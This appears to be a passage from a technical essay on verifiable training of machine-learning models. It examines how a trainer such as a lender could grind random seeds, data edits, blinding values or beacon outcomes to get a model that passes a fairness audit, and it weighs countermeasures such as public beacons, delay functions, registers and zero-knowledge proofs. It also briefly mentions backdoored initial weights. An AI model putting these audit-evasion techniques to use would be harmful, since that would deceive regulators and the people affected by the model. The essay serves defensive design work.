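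The argument fails when the versions are not far apart. A linear model, which has no hidden layer, usually has a single best set of weights, and training gets close to it from any start. Choi and colleagues also construct a two-layer network whose training labels are all zero and whose weights all end at zero, so all its renumbered versions are identical. They leave open what general condition would exclude such degenerate cases. For a particular finished model, one can renumber the units and measure how far apart the versions are.

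The argument has a more serious limit in the lender's case. It counts a run as a miss if it ends at a renumbered copy of the target, even though that copy makes exactly the same decisions. This is right for a forger, who has to account for one particular file of weights. But the lender only wants some model that passes the fairness test, and all 10^2,500 copies of a passing model pass. We therefore can't infer how rarely a seed leads to a particular behaviour from how rarely it leads to particular weights.

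### Sorted commitments in ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system called ZKAudit, in which the data and the weights stay secret. It proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer commits to each example separately, sorts the commitments as in a dictionary and publishes the list.
2. It takes random bits from a public, timestamped source and uses them to set the data order.
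3. It trains in this order and produces zero-knowledge proofs of the steps.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the formula of Choi and colleagues, the seed s depends on the dataset's initial order, which they do not prescribe. A trainer can therefore get a new seed from the same data by swapping two lines in its file. ZKAudit sorts the list, so an entry's position depends only on its value and rearranging the file does not change the seed.

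Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a variant for trainers without a public source of random bits. The trainer builds a Merkle tree over the commitments, uses the root as its random bits, and hashes the root repeatedly if it needs more. They present this as a replacement that requires only a slightly stronger assumption, a random oracle. That is true of the bits themselves, but the Merkle root makes it much easier for a trainer to discard a result it dislikes. Bits from a public source appear after the trainer has published its list of commitments. With the Merkle root, the trainer can compute the data order before anyone else has seen a commitment, then replace the whole list without anyone knowing. The soundness argument for ZKAudit establishes that the trainer cannot alter the hash outputs, but it does not account for repeated attempts.

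ZKAudit's steps also set only the data order. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that training starts from a random initialization or a public pre-trained model, but they give no rule for computing a random initialization from the public bits or from the root. Unless the verifier adds such a rule, a trainer that starts from scratch can choose any initial weights, perhaps even the backdoored ones that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

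Starting from a public pre-trained model removes most of this freedom, because the verifier can compare the starting weights with the published file. The ZKAudit experiments used such models for image classification. Even then, adapting a model to new classes usually means adding a new last layer, which needs its own initial weights. Generating those weights from the root with a generator like G_r would remove the remaining freedom.

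The paper claims protection against "traversal ordering attacks" and cites the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues as its example. But those backdoors are in the random features that the trainer draws before training begins, so a fair data order would not prevent them.

### Does the 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir matter here?

Real hash functions are not random oracles, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge about their own scheme. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov devised an attack that exploits this difference. According to *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026), earlier attacks of this type broke only protocols designed to fail. The new one breaks a natural class of proof systems, some of them used in practice, whichever hash function they use. Fenzi extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. Roughly,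 the cheating prover writes a program that can compute the hash function, which lets the prover prepare for the challenge that the hash will produce.

Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result the most interesting in its area because it rules out general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir, but he considers the situations it covers still highly contrived. Fenzi's assessment differs somewhat, since he calls the proof systems natural. Both assessments are consistent with the view that the program, rather than the proof system, is contrived.

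Verified training can use a hash in two places, to compute the seed and to turn the proof into a single message that needs no replies from the verifier. The 2025 attack targets the proof and makes a verifier accept a false statement. Anyone who hashes the same data gets the same seed s, so this step has no false statement for a verifier to accept. A similar attack on the seed would need a dataset built so that training on it exploits the seed its own hash yields, and the 2025 attack gives no method for building one.

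The attack could still matter if the verifier lets the trainer write the training program, because the trainer might then prove a run that never took place. To counter the attack, Fenzi computes the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, and proves that this restores the security of the underlying protocol.

Even a perfect random oracle would not solve the problem posed by the lender, because Fiat–Shamir is secure only for protocols with what Fenzi calls state-restoration soundness. This means, roughly, that a cheating prover gains nothing useful by rewinding the conversation and asking for another challenge. Designers of proof systems achieve this by making the chance of a lucky challenge tiny, often around 1 in 2^128. The seed the lender needs has a 1 in 200 chance of coming up, so the lender does gain by asking for another challenge.

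### Where a trainer can get fresh draws

A draw is a seed that the trainer can inspect and discard before it has to stand by a result. In cryptography, grinding means hashing many slightly different inputs in search of a favourable output. Choi and colleagues allow draws through s_rand so that a trainer can run several experiments on the same data. Its 32 bits give about 4.3 billion seeds. That many draws would give a forger who needs one particular set of weights only a negligible chance, but the lender would expect to succeed after about 200 draws. A verifier could require s_rand always to be zero.

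That would not stop the grinding, because the trainer could still get new draws in other ways. These follow from how the two schemes work, although neither paper reports an attack that uses them. One way is to edit the data. Choi and colleagues value the formula because any change to the data gives an unrelated seed, but this also means that a trainer looking for a better seed gets a new draw from any harmless edit. In each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a trainer could raise one colour value by one step or leave it alone. That gives 2^50,000 datasets that look the same to a human and contain practically the same information. The lender's edits could be even less conspicuous, since it has ordinary reasons to drop a duplicate record or correct the spelling of a street. A verifier who reads all the data would see nothing wrong with any single version. This source of draws disappears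 only if the trainer could not influence the contents of the file, for example if the procedure prescribes a public dataset with a known hash.

Hiding commitments bring in another source. If a trainer published plain hashes of its customers' records, anyone could guess a record, hash the guess and look for it in the list. A hiding commitment based on hashing therefore includes a random blinding value ρ_i, also known as a salt:

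c_i = H( d_i ‖ ρ_i )

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require a commitment to the data that is both binding and hiding, although they mention a salt explicitly only for the weights. If the data commitments contain blinding values and the seed comes from their Merkle root, the trainer can get a new data order without changing the data by picking another blinding value ρ for one example. This changes the example's commitment, and therefore its place in the sorted list, the root and the seed. Using a public dataset with a known hash doesn't prevent this. An auditor can't detect it even if the trainer later opens every commitment, because blinding values are supposed to be random, and the last one the trainer tried looks no different from the first.

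A trainer can also change the run while keeping the seed. The formula of Choi and colleagues covers the data and s_rand but not the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.001001 does not change s, but in a deep network this small difference can grow over thousands of steps and produce a different model. Hashing the hyperparameters with the data would not help, because each change would then also give the trainer a new seed. The regulator would have to prescribe the hyperparameters, or at least restrict them to a few round values.

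### The recipe itself

Someone also has to decide which hash function to use, how to write the data as bytes and how to turn the seed into weights. Cryptographers learned from elliptic curves how much freedom such decisions leave. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, and everyone who uses an encryption standard based on the curve uses the same b. A dishonest author of a standard might know a secret way to break a small share of curves and choose b to get one of them. To reassure users, several standards compute b from the hash of a published seed and call the curve "verifiably random".

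SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a 2013 web page that grades such constants, quotes an objection M. Scott raised in 1999, shortly after the American standards institute NIST announced its curves. Scott argued that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the people choosing the seed, they could try a million seeds to find a weak one.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) carried out such a search in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a paper written tongue in cheek as advice to a saboteur. As a stand-in for a secret weakness, they required b to begin with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens once in 2^32 tries. With 41 graphics cards, they found such a 256-bit curve within 7 hours. The group, which calls itself the BADA55 Research Team, reports that it generated about 2^50 hashed curves in roughly two days on these cards and picked three of them to publish. All three have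 such a b, satisfy the public security criteria and pass the hash check. The team points out that this check verifies only a hash computation, so a curve would pass even if no randomness had gone into its seed.

Each of these cards computed 170 million hashes per second, enough to try every value of s_rand in about 25 seconds. This overstates how fast a trainer could search, because checking whether b begins with the right digits takes only a hash, whereas checking whether a model passes a test usually requires training it. The trainer can search at such speeds only for properties it can check before training, such as which examples end up in the validation set. Even then, it has to expand each seed as well as hash it.

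The German consortium Brainpool objected to unexplained seeds and took its own from the digits of the constant e. Bernstein and colleagues showed that this still leaves room for manipulation. They allowed only 17 well-known constants and their reciprocals, varied the other details within plausible limits, and obtained millions of curves. That is enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects only one in a million.

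*New VPR curves* (2015), by the BADA55 Research Team, presents two of the results and gives an innocent reason for nearly every choice. The recipe for the first curve uses a simple counter, a more modern hash function than Brainpool's, and cos(1), because an older standard uses sin(1). The digits BADA55 nevertheless appear in one of the coefficients, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 1 in 2^17. When a critic complained that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice, the team, which had generated about a million curves to pick from, produced another such curve from e.

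The BADA55 Research Team discovered that Brainpool's standard procedure had not generated any of its standard curves below 512 bits, and concluded that apparently nobody had ever tried to verify them.

A recipe for training has at least as many details. One can hash an image file or its decoded pixels, and a text or its tokens. One can expand a single seed for everything or compute separate seeds for the weights and the data order, and there are several ways to turn uniform numbers into Gaussian ones. Ten such decisions with two defensible options each make 1,024 recipes, and the lender would expect about five of them to give it a passing model. Choi and colleagues require a publicly known hash function and a publicly agreed generator for the data order, but they let the trainer specify the last stage of generating the initial weights in the hyperparameters it submits. It would be safer for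 someone other than the trainer to fix the entire recipe before the trainer collects its data.

SafeCurves calls a procedure "fully rigid" if its designers have explained every choice, and "manipulatable" if it takes a large unexplained input through which someone can search. Even a flawless procedure for hashing a dataset is manipulatable if the trainer controls the dataset, because the dataset is the large input. Curve designers could avoid the problem by having no such input, but verified training needs data, so the remaining option is to add an input that the trainer does not control. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* did this for elliptic curves, using the results of many national lotteries from February 2016.

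## What changes when the seed comes from outside the trainer?

A lottery result makes a fair seed only for someone who settled everything else before the draw. A trainer that takes its seed from outside therefore has to work in a set order:

1. It fixes the data, the training code and all settings.
2. It publishes a commitment c to them, with a reliable date.
3. It waits for a random value B that a named source issues later.
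4. It computes the seed s = H(c ‖ B).
5. It trains with the random choices that follow from s.

The lender can still prepare thousands of near-identical versions of its file, but it has to publish one before it learns which seed that version gets.

### Why the order matters

If the commitment c leaves out a setting, such as the learning rate, the trainer can still adjust it once it knows the seed, as in the hash-only scheme. Including every setting in c prevents this, because the trainer then has to choose the settings before it knows B.

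If B appears before the trainer publishes c, the trainer can try one blinding value after another, compute H(c ‖ B) for each, and publish only the commitment whose seed it likes. The outside value then adds no protection. If the trainer computes the seed before B appears, it can hash only c, as in the hash-only scheme. If it trains before it has a seed, it must make up its own random choices, and the verifier will detect this only if the proof covers the step from seed to choices.

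The rule also has to specify the value in advance, for example as "the first one issued at least an hour after the date of c". The quicknet service that drand (2023) announced issues a value every 3 seconds, so a trainer that could choose its value afterwards would have 28,800 to pick from for each day. The rule includes an hour's margin because dates are imprecise. A trainer might prove the date of c by placing it in a Bitcoin block. A new block appears about every ten minutes, and quicknet issues some 200 values in that time, so a trainer that sends c just before the next block may already have seen most of them.

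Using B itself as the seed would be simpler, but if B leaked early, the trainer could tailor its data to that seed. Hashing B with c makes this much harder. The ZKAudit protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues follows the same order but does not specify which of the later values the trainer must use.

### A value from the verifier

The simplest outside source is the verifier, who sends B after receiving c. This needs one message and no third party, and the verifier can count how often a trainer asks for B.

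The verifier sees c before choosing B, so it could try to pick a seed that makes the trainer fail. While the data stays hidden, the verifier can't train the model itself, so it has little basis for choosing such a seed. A verifier with a copy of the data could search for a bad seed the same way the lender searched for a good one.

Manuel Blum's 1981 protocol for flipping a coin by telephone removes this power. The trainer picks a random number a and publishes a commitment to it along with c. The verifier replies with a random number b. The trainer then opens its commitment, and both sides compute B = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ gives 1 at each bit where the two numbers differ and 0 elsewhere. If either side picked its number at random, B is random too, whatever the other side did.

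However, the trainer learns B first, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim a broken connection and refuse to open a. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages fully solves this problem, because in any two-party protocol with r rounds, one side can bias the coin by an amount on the order of 1/r. In practice, the verifier sets a short deadline for opening a and penalizes a missed deadline by counting it as a failed run.

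Neither method would convince an outsider, because a regulator and a lender who collude can agree on a and b beforehand and leave a record that looks the same as an honest one. If the proof is meant for the public, the random value has to come from a source that neither of them controls.

### Beacons with known operators

The idea of a public random beacon comes from Michael Rabin. *Committee selection in DAG distributed ledgers and applications* (2021) describes it as a service that broadcasts a random number at regular intervals, and notes that a centralized service has trouble guaranteeing that nobody can predict the numbers.

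NIST runs a public randomness beacon. It issues pulses at a set interval, such as once a minute, each with a fresh 512-bit random string. NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* dates the prototype to 2013 and the second version to 2018. The document is a 2019 draft by Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, and was still in development in January 2025. Users have to trust NIST, since an insider could learn a pulse's value early or choose it.

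A trainer that learns B before publishing c can search through blinding values, so learning B early is as useful to it as choosing B. A beacon for training seeds must therefore produce values that no one, including its operators, can predict or bias.

drand spreads the trust over a group of organizations, the League of Entropy. Before the League existed, single entities ran all the public beacons, as Cloudflare, one of its members, recalls in an interview with drand. The nodes jointly create a signing key of which each holds only a share. In every round, each node signs the round's message with its share, and enough of these partial signatures combine into one full signature, whose hash is the random value. Anyone can check it against the group's public key. For a given key and message there is only one valid signature, so the nodes cannot choose the value, even if they all collude.

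A group of nodes with enough shares could, however, compute quicknet's random values early. Anyone can predict the message of a future round, so the group could sign next year's message today. drand's *security model* assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are malicious. It also notes that participants can skew the distribution of the joint key when they create it. drand's developers believe this is harmless for their type of signature, but a strict proof is still missing.

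A trainer can also be required to use both beacons, with s = H(c ‖ B₁ ‖ B₂), where B₁ is a NIST pulse issued after c and B₂ is a drand value issued after B₁. The order matters here too, because if NIST's pulse came last, a corrupt insider at NIST could look at drand's value and pick a pulse to suit it. With drand last, the insider has to choose B₁ without knowing B₂. A corrupt majority at drand knows B₂ in advance but not B₁, so the trainer would have to corrupt both beacons.

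A newer beacon, CURBy, takes its bits from measurements on entangled particles. According to Quantum Computing Report, it produced 512-bit outputs in 99.7 percent of attempts over its first 40 days, and users can audit them through public logs. The quantum measurements are evidence that nobody could have known the bits beforehand, but failed attempts still leave room for manipulation. With any beacon, if the rule is to use the next value after an outage, an operator that can fake an outage after seeing a bad value can give a friendly trainer another draw. Public logs would at least make frequent outages visible.

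### Blockchains as beacons

A blockchain produces hard-to-predict values as a by-product and can also timestamp the commitment. But its participants are anonymous, and the trainer may be one of them.

In Bitcoin, the natural source is the hash of a named future block. Miners compete to find each block, and a miner that dislikes the hash of a block it has found can throw the block away and forgo the reward. Suppose the trainer has a share p of all mining power, and a share q of possible hashes would give it a model it likes. It gets another chance whenever it finds an unsuitable block itself, so its overall chance of a suitable one is

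q / (1 − p(1 − q))

For the lender, q is 1/200, or 0.5 percent. If it controlled a tenth of the world's Bitcoin mining power, it could raise its chance to about 0.56 percent by discarding blocks, but it would lose a block reward for each one.

Researchers have studied RANDAO, the Ethereum blockchain's random value, much more closely. Ethereum's participants, called validators, lock up money as stake. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch. In each slot, one randomly chosen validator may propose a block. The proposer signs the epoch number, and the system XORs the hash of that signature with the current RANDAO value. Since the proposer has only one valid signature, it can influence the result only by publishing or withholding its block.

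The last proposers in an epoch know how publishing or withholding their blocks will change the random value. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, give the example of someone who controls the last two slots. Once the block before those slots is out, that person can compute the outcome of each of four choices: publishing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Someone who controls the last k slots has 2^k choices.

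RANDAO determines who proposes blocks in a later epoch, and proposers earn money, so a participant has a reason to manipulate it to win more slots. Alpturer and Weinberg computed the best strategy for doing so by modelling the decision as a game over many epochs, in which withholding a block forfeits one slot now but may gain several later. With this strategy, a manipulator with 5 percent of the stake gets 5.048 percent of the slots, one with 10 percent gets 10.19 percent, and one with 20 percent gets 20.68 percent.

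In a follow-up, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) dropped the assumption that every block is worth the same. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is what a proposer can earn by choosing and ordering the transactions in its block. In one of their models, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks. A manipulator with 20 percent of the stake then earns 4.8 percent more than an honest validator, compared with 3.4 percent more if all blocks are worth the same. With 35 percent of the stake, the advantage is about 14 or 15 percent, compared with under 6 percent. They call these reward models stylized and note that profits from consecutive blocks are still weak on Ethereum. Longer epochs reduced the gain in every model, and a penalty for missed slots near the end of an epoch could make honest behaviour close to optimal.

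For a training seed, the number of outcomes on offer matters more than the share of slots won. If each slot goes to the trainer with probability α, it controls exactly the last k slots with probability (1 − α)α^k, so the average number of outcomes it can choose from is

Σ (1 − α) α^k · 2^k = (1 − α) / (1 − 2α), for α below one half

That comes to 1.06 for 5 percent of the stake and 1.33 for 20 percent. Holding 20 percent would raise the lender's chance from 0.5 percent to about 0.66 percent. Alpturer and colleagues put the total stake at roughly $80 billion, so this small improvement would require a stake of about $16 billion.

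This estimate is probably too low, because it covers only a trainer that waits to see which slots it gets. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, warn that large stakers could temporarily collude when they foresee a lucrative slot, and manipulate several epochs in a row to get it. Their forum post *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* reports simulations in which a strong enough attacker can secure virtually any future slot, or a whole range of them. If that range covers the end of the epoch that the training rule names, the trainer has many outcomes to choose from. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, describe attackers who also split the chain to remove other people's blocks. The researchers know of no more powerful strategy than combining this with withholding. They found no statistically significant traces of such manipulation on Ethereum.

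A trainer without any stake could pay a validator to bias the seed. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working contract for this, called PayToBias. A validator that controls the last k slots reveals its k contributions, bidders offer money for the outcomes they want, and the validator has an incentive to produce the outcome with the highest total bids. The penalties that Alpturer and colleagues propose would raise the price, but they are sized for the ordinary rewards of proposing blocks, and a lender may value its model more than that.

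All of these manipulators have little time. A validator with the last two slots has less than half a minute to decide, and a Bitcoin miner has to publish before a competitor finds a block. In that time, the trainer would have to find out which possible seed leads to a model it likes. This is feasible for the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues, which trains in about a second, but not for a network that trains for days, unless the trainer only cares about something it can check without training.

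### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function creates the same shortage of time on purpose. It takes a long series of steps to compute, which nobody can do in parallel, but anyone can check the result quickly. The usual construction squares a number x over and over, T times:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help, and a short proof spares the verifier the repetition. (Nobody may know the prime factors of N, because they allow a shortcut.)

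The delay function solves a problem in joint protocols similar to the one with Blum's coin flip. In a commit-reveal protocol, as *RANDGENER* (2023) describes it, all participants first publish commitments to random numbers, then open them and combine the numbers. Whoever opens last already knows the result and can decide not to open. If the participants feed the combined numbers into a delay function that takes an hour, and contributions close after ten minutes, the last participant has to decide before it can know the result. In the Unicorn protocol, participants can skip the commitments. The drawback, according to *RANDGENER*, is that someone has to compute the delay function every time the protocol runs. This seems bearable for training seeds, because a trainer needs only one seed per training run, and an hour is short compared with most training runs.

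The method's security depends on the speed of the fastest computer. An attacker whose hardware runs ten times faster than expected finishes the hour-long computation in six minutes, before the deadline. *Implementation Study of Cost-Effective Verification for Pietrzak's Verifiable Delay Function in Ethereum* (2024) cites work by Leurent and others suggesting that it might be possible to distribute the squarings over several machines. Designers can leave a generous margin between the deadline and the expected computing time.

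### Many registrations for one pulse

A perfect beacon guarantees that each commitment gets a fair seed, but it doesn't limit how many commitments a trainer publishes. Before a pulse B, the lender can publish M commitments c₁ to c_M to the same data, each with its own blinding value. After the pulse, it has M unrelated seeds, H(c₁ ‖ B) to H(c_M ‖ B). It can train with all of them and prove the run it likes without disclosing the others. It can also register and train one run at a time, abandoning the run if the model fails the fairness test and registering again for a later pulse. Either way it gets M draws, and with 200 registrations it has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one passing model.

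If the lender may publish one Merkle root over 200 commitments and later open only one of them, a single entry in the public record gives it the same choice as 200 separate entries. The rule must therefore require a commitment that can open to only one dataset with one set of settings.

The obvious remedy is a public register that lists every commitment under the trainer's name, so that the verifier can count them. Unposted attempts do no harm here, unlike with SciCheck's ledger, because nobody can try out the official seed before registering. But the verifier has to specify which register to use, since a trainer with entries in five registers would show only the most flattering one. The register must also refuse anonymous entries. On an ordinary blockchain, anyone can post from a new address for a small fee, and because the commitments hide their contents, the verifier can't tell from them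 that 200 entries from 200 addresses contain the same loan file.

Binding registrations to an identity addresses this. A regulator could issue each lender one signed ticket per approval and require the ticket's number in the hash. This caps M at the number of tickets, but the lender may be able to get more through subsidiaries, or through a contractor that applies in its own name and then sells it the model. A stricter version leaves the commitment out of the hash and computes s = H(identity ‖ B), so all of a lender's registrations for one pulse share a seed, and new blinding values don't change it. But the lender can still register 200 slightly different files, and in a deep network each may well lead to a different model from the same seed.

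Deposits make abandoned draws expensive instead of limiting the number of draws. The lender pays an amount D for each registration and gets it back when it delivers a proof for that run, whether or not the model passes. If a passing model is worth V and a share q of seeds produces one, another draw is worth qV on average, so abandoning a run to try again is unprofitable once D exceeds qV. With V at one million dollars and q at 1/200, a deposit just over 5,000 dollars is enough. But the regulator needs to know V and q, and lenders have a strong incentive to understate V. A large deposit is also hard on small firms. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes a similar trade-off for penalties on fabricated work. An infinite penalty would deter cheating but require infinite collateral from every trainer, so the paper aims for penalties near zero.

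To recover its deposits, the lender would have to prove its failed runs too. Garg and colleagues' figures imply 70 minutes per proof, so 200 proofs would take almost ten days. More importantly, the register would then contain 199 proven failures and one success, and the regulator could take the failures into account when judging the success.

A weaker rule lets trainers abandon a run if they disclose it and give a reason. A crash doesn't justify a new seed if training is exactly repeatable, because the trainer can restart with the old seed and get the same model. A genuine mistake in the data or a badly chosen learning rate does justify a new registration, but a trainer could register such mistakes on purpose to have an excuse for abandoning the run if it dislikes the seed. The verifier cannot easily tell deliberate mistakes from honest ones, but it can limit how many it accepts.

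### Seeds in distributed training

Several systems in which strangers train a model together already derive random choices from public values, mostly to stop participants from avoiding work.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes a scheme that pays whoever completes a training task. The scheme computes the seed as Hash(prev_block, prover_id), where prev_block is the previous block of the chain and prover_id is the trainer's identity. Including the block stops people from submitting a task they have already solved and collecting the reward at once, because the new seed forces them to train again. Including the identity protects against theft, because if someone else claims a trainer's model, the trainer can show that the seed was computed from their own identity.

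The reward in this scheme pays for computation regardless of which model results, so a trainer has no reason to look for a better seed. But the paper also suggests using the scheme for credit evaluation and for grading in education and hiring, where the outcome matters. A lender could register under many identities, receive a different seed for each, and keep the model it prefers. The hash also leaves out the data, so the lender must submit the task before the block appears to rule out choosing data to suit the seed.

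Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a language model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Volunteers' computers generated the attempts, and trusted central machines updated the weights. A volunteer free to pick its own problems could choose easy ones, or ones it had already solved. Each computer therefore had to select its problems with

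seed = node address · step + number of submissions for this step

and validators repeated the selection to check it. Skipping a hard problem does not help within a step, because the seed changes only after a submission. But the formula contains nothing unpredictable. A volunteer can compute its problems for all future steps, so it could sit out the hard steps or create new addresses until one gets easy problems. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report any such attack, and their system has to invite each computer before it can contribute, which offers a chance to limit new addresses. The seed also fixes only the problems. The validators check the wording of the answers statistically, so a volunteer could perhaps generate several answers and submit the best.

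Templar's system, Gauntlet, faces another kind of shirking. Participants in a round each train on some data and upload a proposed change to the weights, where everyone can see it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, worried that some would copy another participant's upload, or register several times and submit the same work under each name. Gauntlet therefore assigns data to each participant by a function of a seed, the participant and the round. A validator measures how much an upload improves the model on the participant's assigned data and on random other data, and keeps a running score:

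μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(improvement on assigned data − improvement on other data)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. Someone who really trained on the assigned data usually does better on it, so μ rises. A copied upload does about equally well on both, and μ stays near zero. Since μ multiplies the participant's rating, so does the pay. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), the same group used the method for a model with 72 billion parameters, and gave a negative score to participants whose uploads helped more on random data than on their own.

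This check is deliberately much looser than a proof of training, because Gauntlet is meant to encourage participants to find better ways to train. It also discourages multiple registration in an unusual way, by squaring the scores before dividing the rewards. If scores were proportional to computing power, ten processors working as one participant would score 10 and earn 100 shares, while ten separate participants would earn 1 share each, or 10 in total. This kind of rule would not deter the lender, because it needs only its best run and doesn't care what the others earn.

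### The sources compared

A trainer can use multiple registrations with any of these sources, so the last column lists only what each source adds.

| Source of the seed | Whom or what one must trust | Delay | How the trainer could get another draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the verifier | The verifier, not to collude with the trainer | One message | Ask again, or go to another verifier |
| Coin flip with the verifier | At least one of the two | Three messages | Refuse to open its number and start over |
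| NIST beacon | NIST and its staff | About a minute | Learn a pulse early from an insider |
| drand (quicknet) | At least half of the nodes | 3 seconds | Get future values from a colluding majority |
| NIST pulse, then drand value | Either of the two | About a minute | Corrupt both |
| Bitcoin block hash | That the trainer has little mining power | About 10 minutes, plus time for the block to become final | Discard blocks, or pay a miner to do so |
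| Ethereum's RANDAO | That the trainer doesn't control the end of the epoch | 6.4 minutes per epoch, plus time to become final | Withhold blocks, split the chain or buy an outcome |
| Joint protocol with a delay function | That nobody computes the function much faster than expected | As long as the designers choose, for example an hour | Compute the result before the deadline on faster hardware |

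## How does a proof enforce the seed, and can the seed stay secret?

Suppose the lender has registered its data, waited for the beacon and computed its seed s. It now has to prove that the training run used s. The regulator can require this by changing the statement behind the proof. Instead of accepting any randomness r that fits, it asks the lender to prove that

there exist data D and weights W, matching c_D and c_W, such that W = Train(D; G(s)).

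G is the agreed generator, including the conversion into Gaussian numbers. The verifier computes the seed s itself from the registration and the beacon. Because the trainer no longer supplies the randomness, only one model satisfies the statement for each dataset. This works as long as s can be public, but if the trainer has to hide its random choices, the proof must cover more.

### Checking a public seed

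If the seed is public, the verifier can generate the initial weights and data order itself and use them as fixed inputs when it checks the proof. The protocol of Garg and colleagues suits this because it already treats the initial weights as public. The verifier's extra work is small. At 32 bits per weight, generating the initial weights of a model with 13 billion weights takes about 1.6 billion SHA-256 hashes, which one graphics card from the BADA55 experiment would compute in about 10 seconds.

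The data order is harder to check because the verifier knows which record should come first but sees only commitments to the records. Garg and colleagues use a permutation check from an earlier proof system, Plonk. Let f₁ to f_n be the committed values in their original order, g₁ to g_n the values in the order in which training used them, and π the prescribed order, so that an honest trainer has g_i = f_π(i). The trainer commits to both lists, the verifier picks two random numbers β and γ, and the trainer proves that

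∏ (f_i + β·i + γ) = ∏ (g_i + β·π(i) + γ)

If every value is in its place, the two products have the same factors in a different order. If one value is out of place, the products are different polynomials in β and γ, and they agree for very few choices of these numbers. Garg and colleagues' benchmark dataset has about 2^28 values, and their arithmetic uses a 128-bit field, so a wrong order would satisfy this equation with probability at most about 2^−100.

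The β terms enforce the order. Without them, the equation shows only that training used each committed value once, in an order the trainer could choose, and both sorting attacks by Shumailov and colleagues would pass. A verifier who hears that a system "proves the shuffle" should therefore ask whether it checks the order or only that each value was used once.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (VFT) uses a similar approach for language models in its public mode. The verifier recomputes the indices of a minibatch, then the trainer uses Merkle paths to show that the examples at those indices belong to the committed dataset. The trainer publishes the seed alongside its dataset commitment, so it could still choose the two together. To make the seed fair, the regulator would have to replace it with one computed from a later beacon value.

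VFT proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Its prover takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of these matrices, and the final check takes less than 200 milliseconds. One pass over its 200,000 examples in minibatches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take 15 to 27 hours.

### What a public order reveals

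If the sampling order is public, an outsider can see that, say, step 40 used the record in position 4,211. This means little to someone who doesn't know whose record that is, but if the lender's file is sorted by application date, a customer or a former employee may be able to guess.

The position becomes dangerous once someone can also see the weights before and after the step. In logistic regression with a single record x per step, the weights change by

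−η (f(w·x) − y) x

where f(w·x) is the model's prediction and y the true outcome. The change is a multiple of x, so two successive checkpoints reveal the applicant's whole record up to a scale factor. A minibatch of 64 records gives a mixture that is harder to take apart. A proof that hides all intermediate weights doesn't expose any of this, but a lender that also releases checkpoints should treat the order as sensitive.

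Public initial weights raise a milder form of the same concern. If the lender releases its final model, anyone can subtract the initial weights to get the sum of all updates. Fine-tuning usually allows this anyway, because it starts from a published model.

### Expanding a hidden seed inside the proof

If the seed is hidden, the verifier can't run the generator, so the trainer has to prove that it ran it correctly. It publishes a commitment c_s to the seed before training, and later proves that

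there exist D, s and W, matching c_D, c_s and c_W, such that W = Train(D; G(s)).

To perform a hidden shuffle, the trainer gives each example a pseudorandom 64-bit key computed from the seed, the epoch and the example's position, then sorts the examples by key. It then proves that it computed the keys correctly, that they increase along the sorted list, and that the sorted list contains the same pairs of key and example as the original. A product check without β is enough for the last part because the keys already determine the order.

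Proof systems express a computation as constraints, which are simple equations, and the trainer's work grows with their number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 7,500 constraints for one SHA-256 block, 90 for a multiplication followed by an addition, 250 for a logarithm and 200 for a square root. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much work hiding the seed adds. For a fully connected network with 10 million weights and minibatches of 64, one training step needs about 1.9 billion multiplications, or 173 billion constraints if the trainer proves each one separately. One SHA-256 block yields eight 32-bit numbers. If a cosine needs as many constraints as a logarithm, the random choices add the following.

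| Random choice | Constraints | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million Gaussian initial weights | 26 billion | Once per run |
| Keys to shuffle 50,000 examples | 94 million | Once per epoch |
| Dropout decision for one unit | 940, against 90,000 to compute a unit with 1,000 inputs | For every example at every step |
| Gaussian noise on 10 million gradients | 26 billion | Every step |

On this estimate, a hidden shuffle adds almost nothing to each step, and even fresh noise for every weight adds only about 15 percent. Hashing takes a larger share of the work in systems that prove matrix products more efficiently. Many recent provers use the sumcheck protocol, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains can prove a matrix product with work proportional to the size of the matrices. The multiplications then take much less work, while the hashing takes as much as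 before. The trainer can reduce the hashing work by using a hash function designed for proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures for one such function, Poseidon, imply about 50 constraints per hash, 150 times fewer than for SHA-256.

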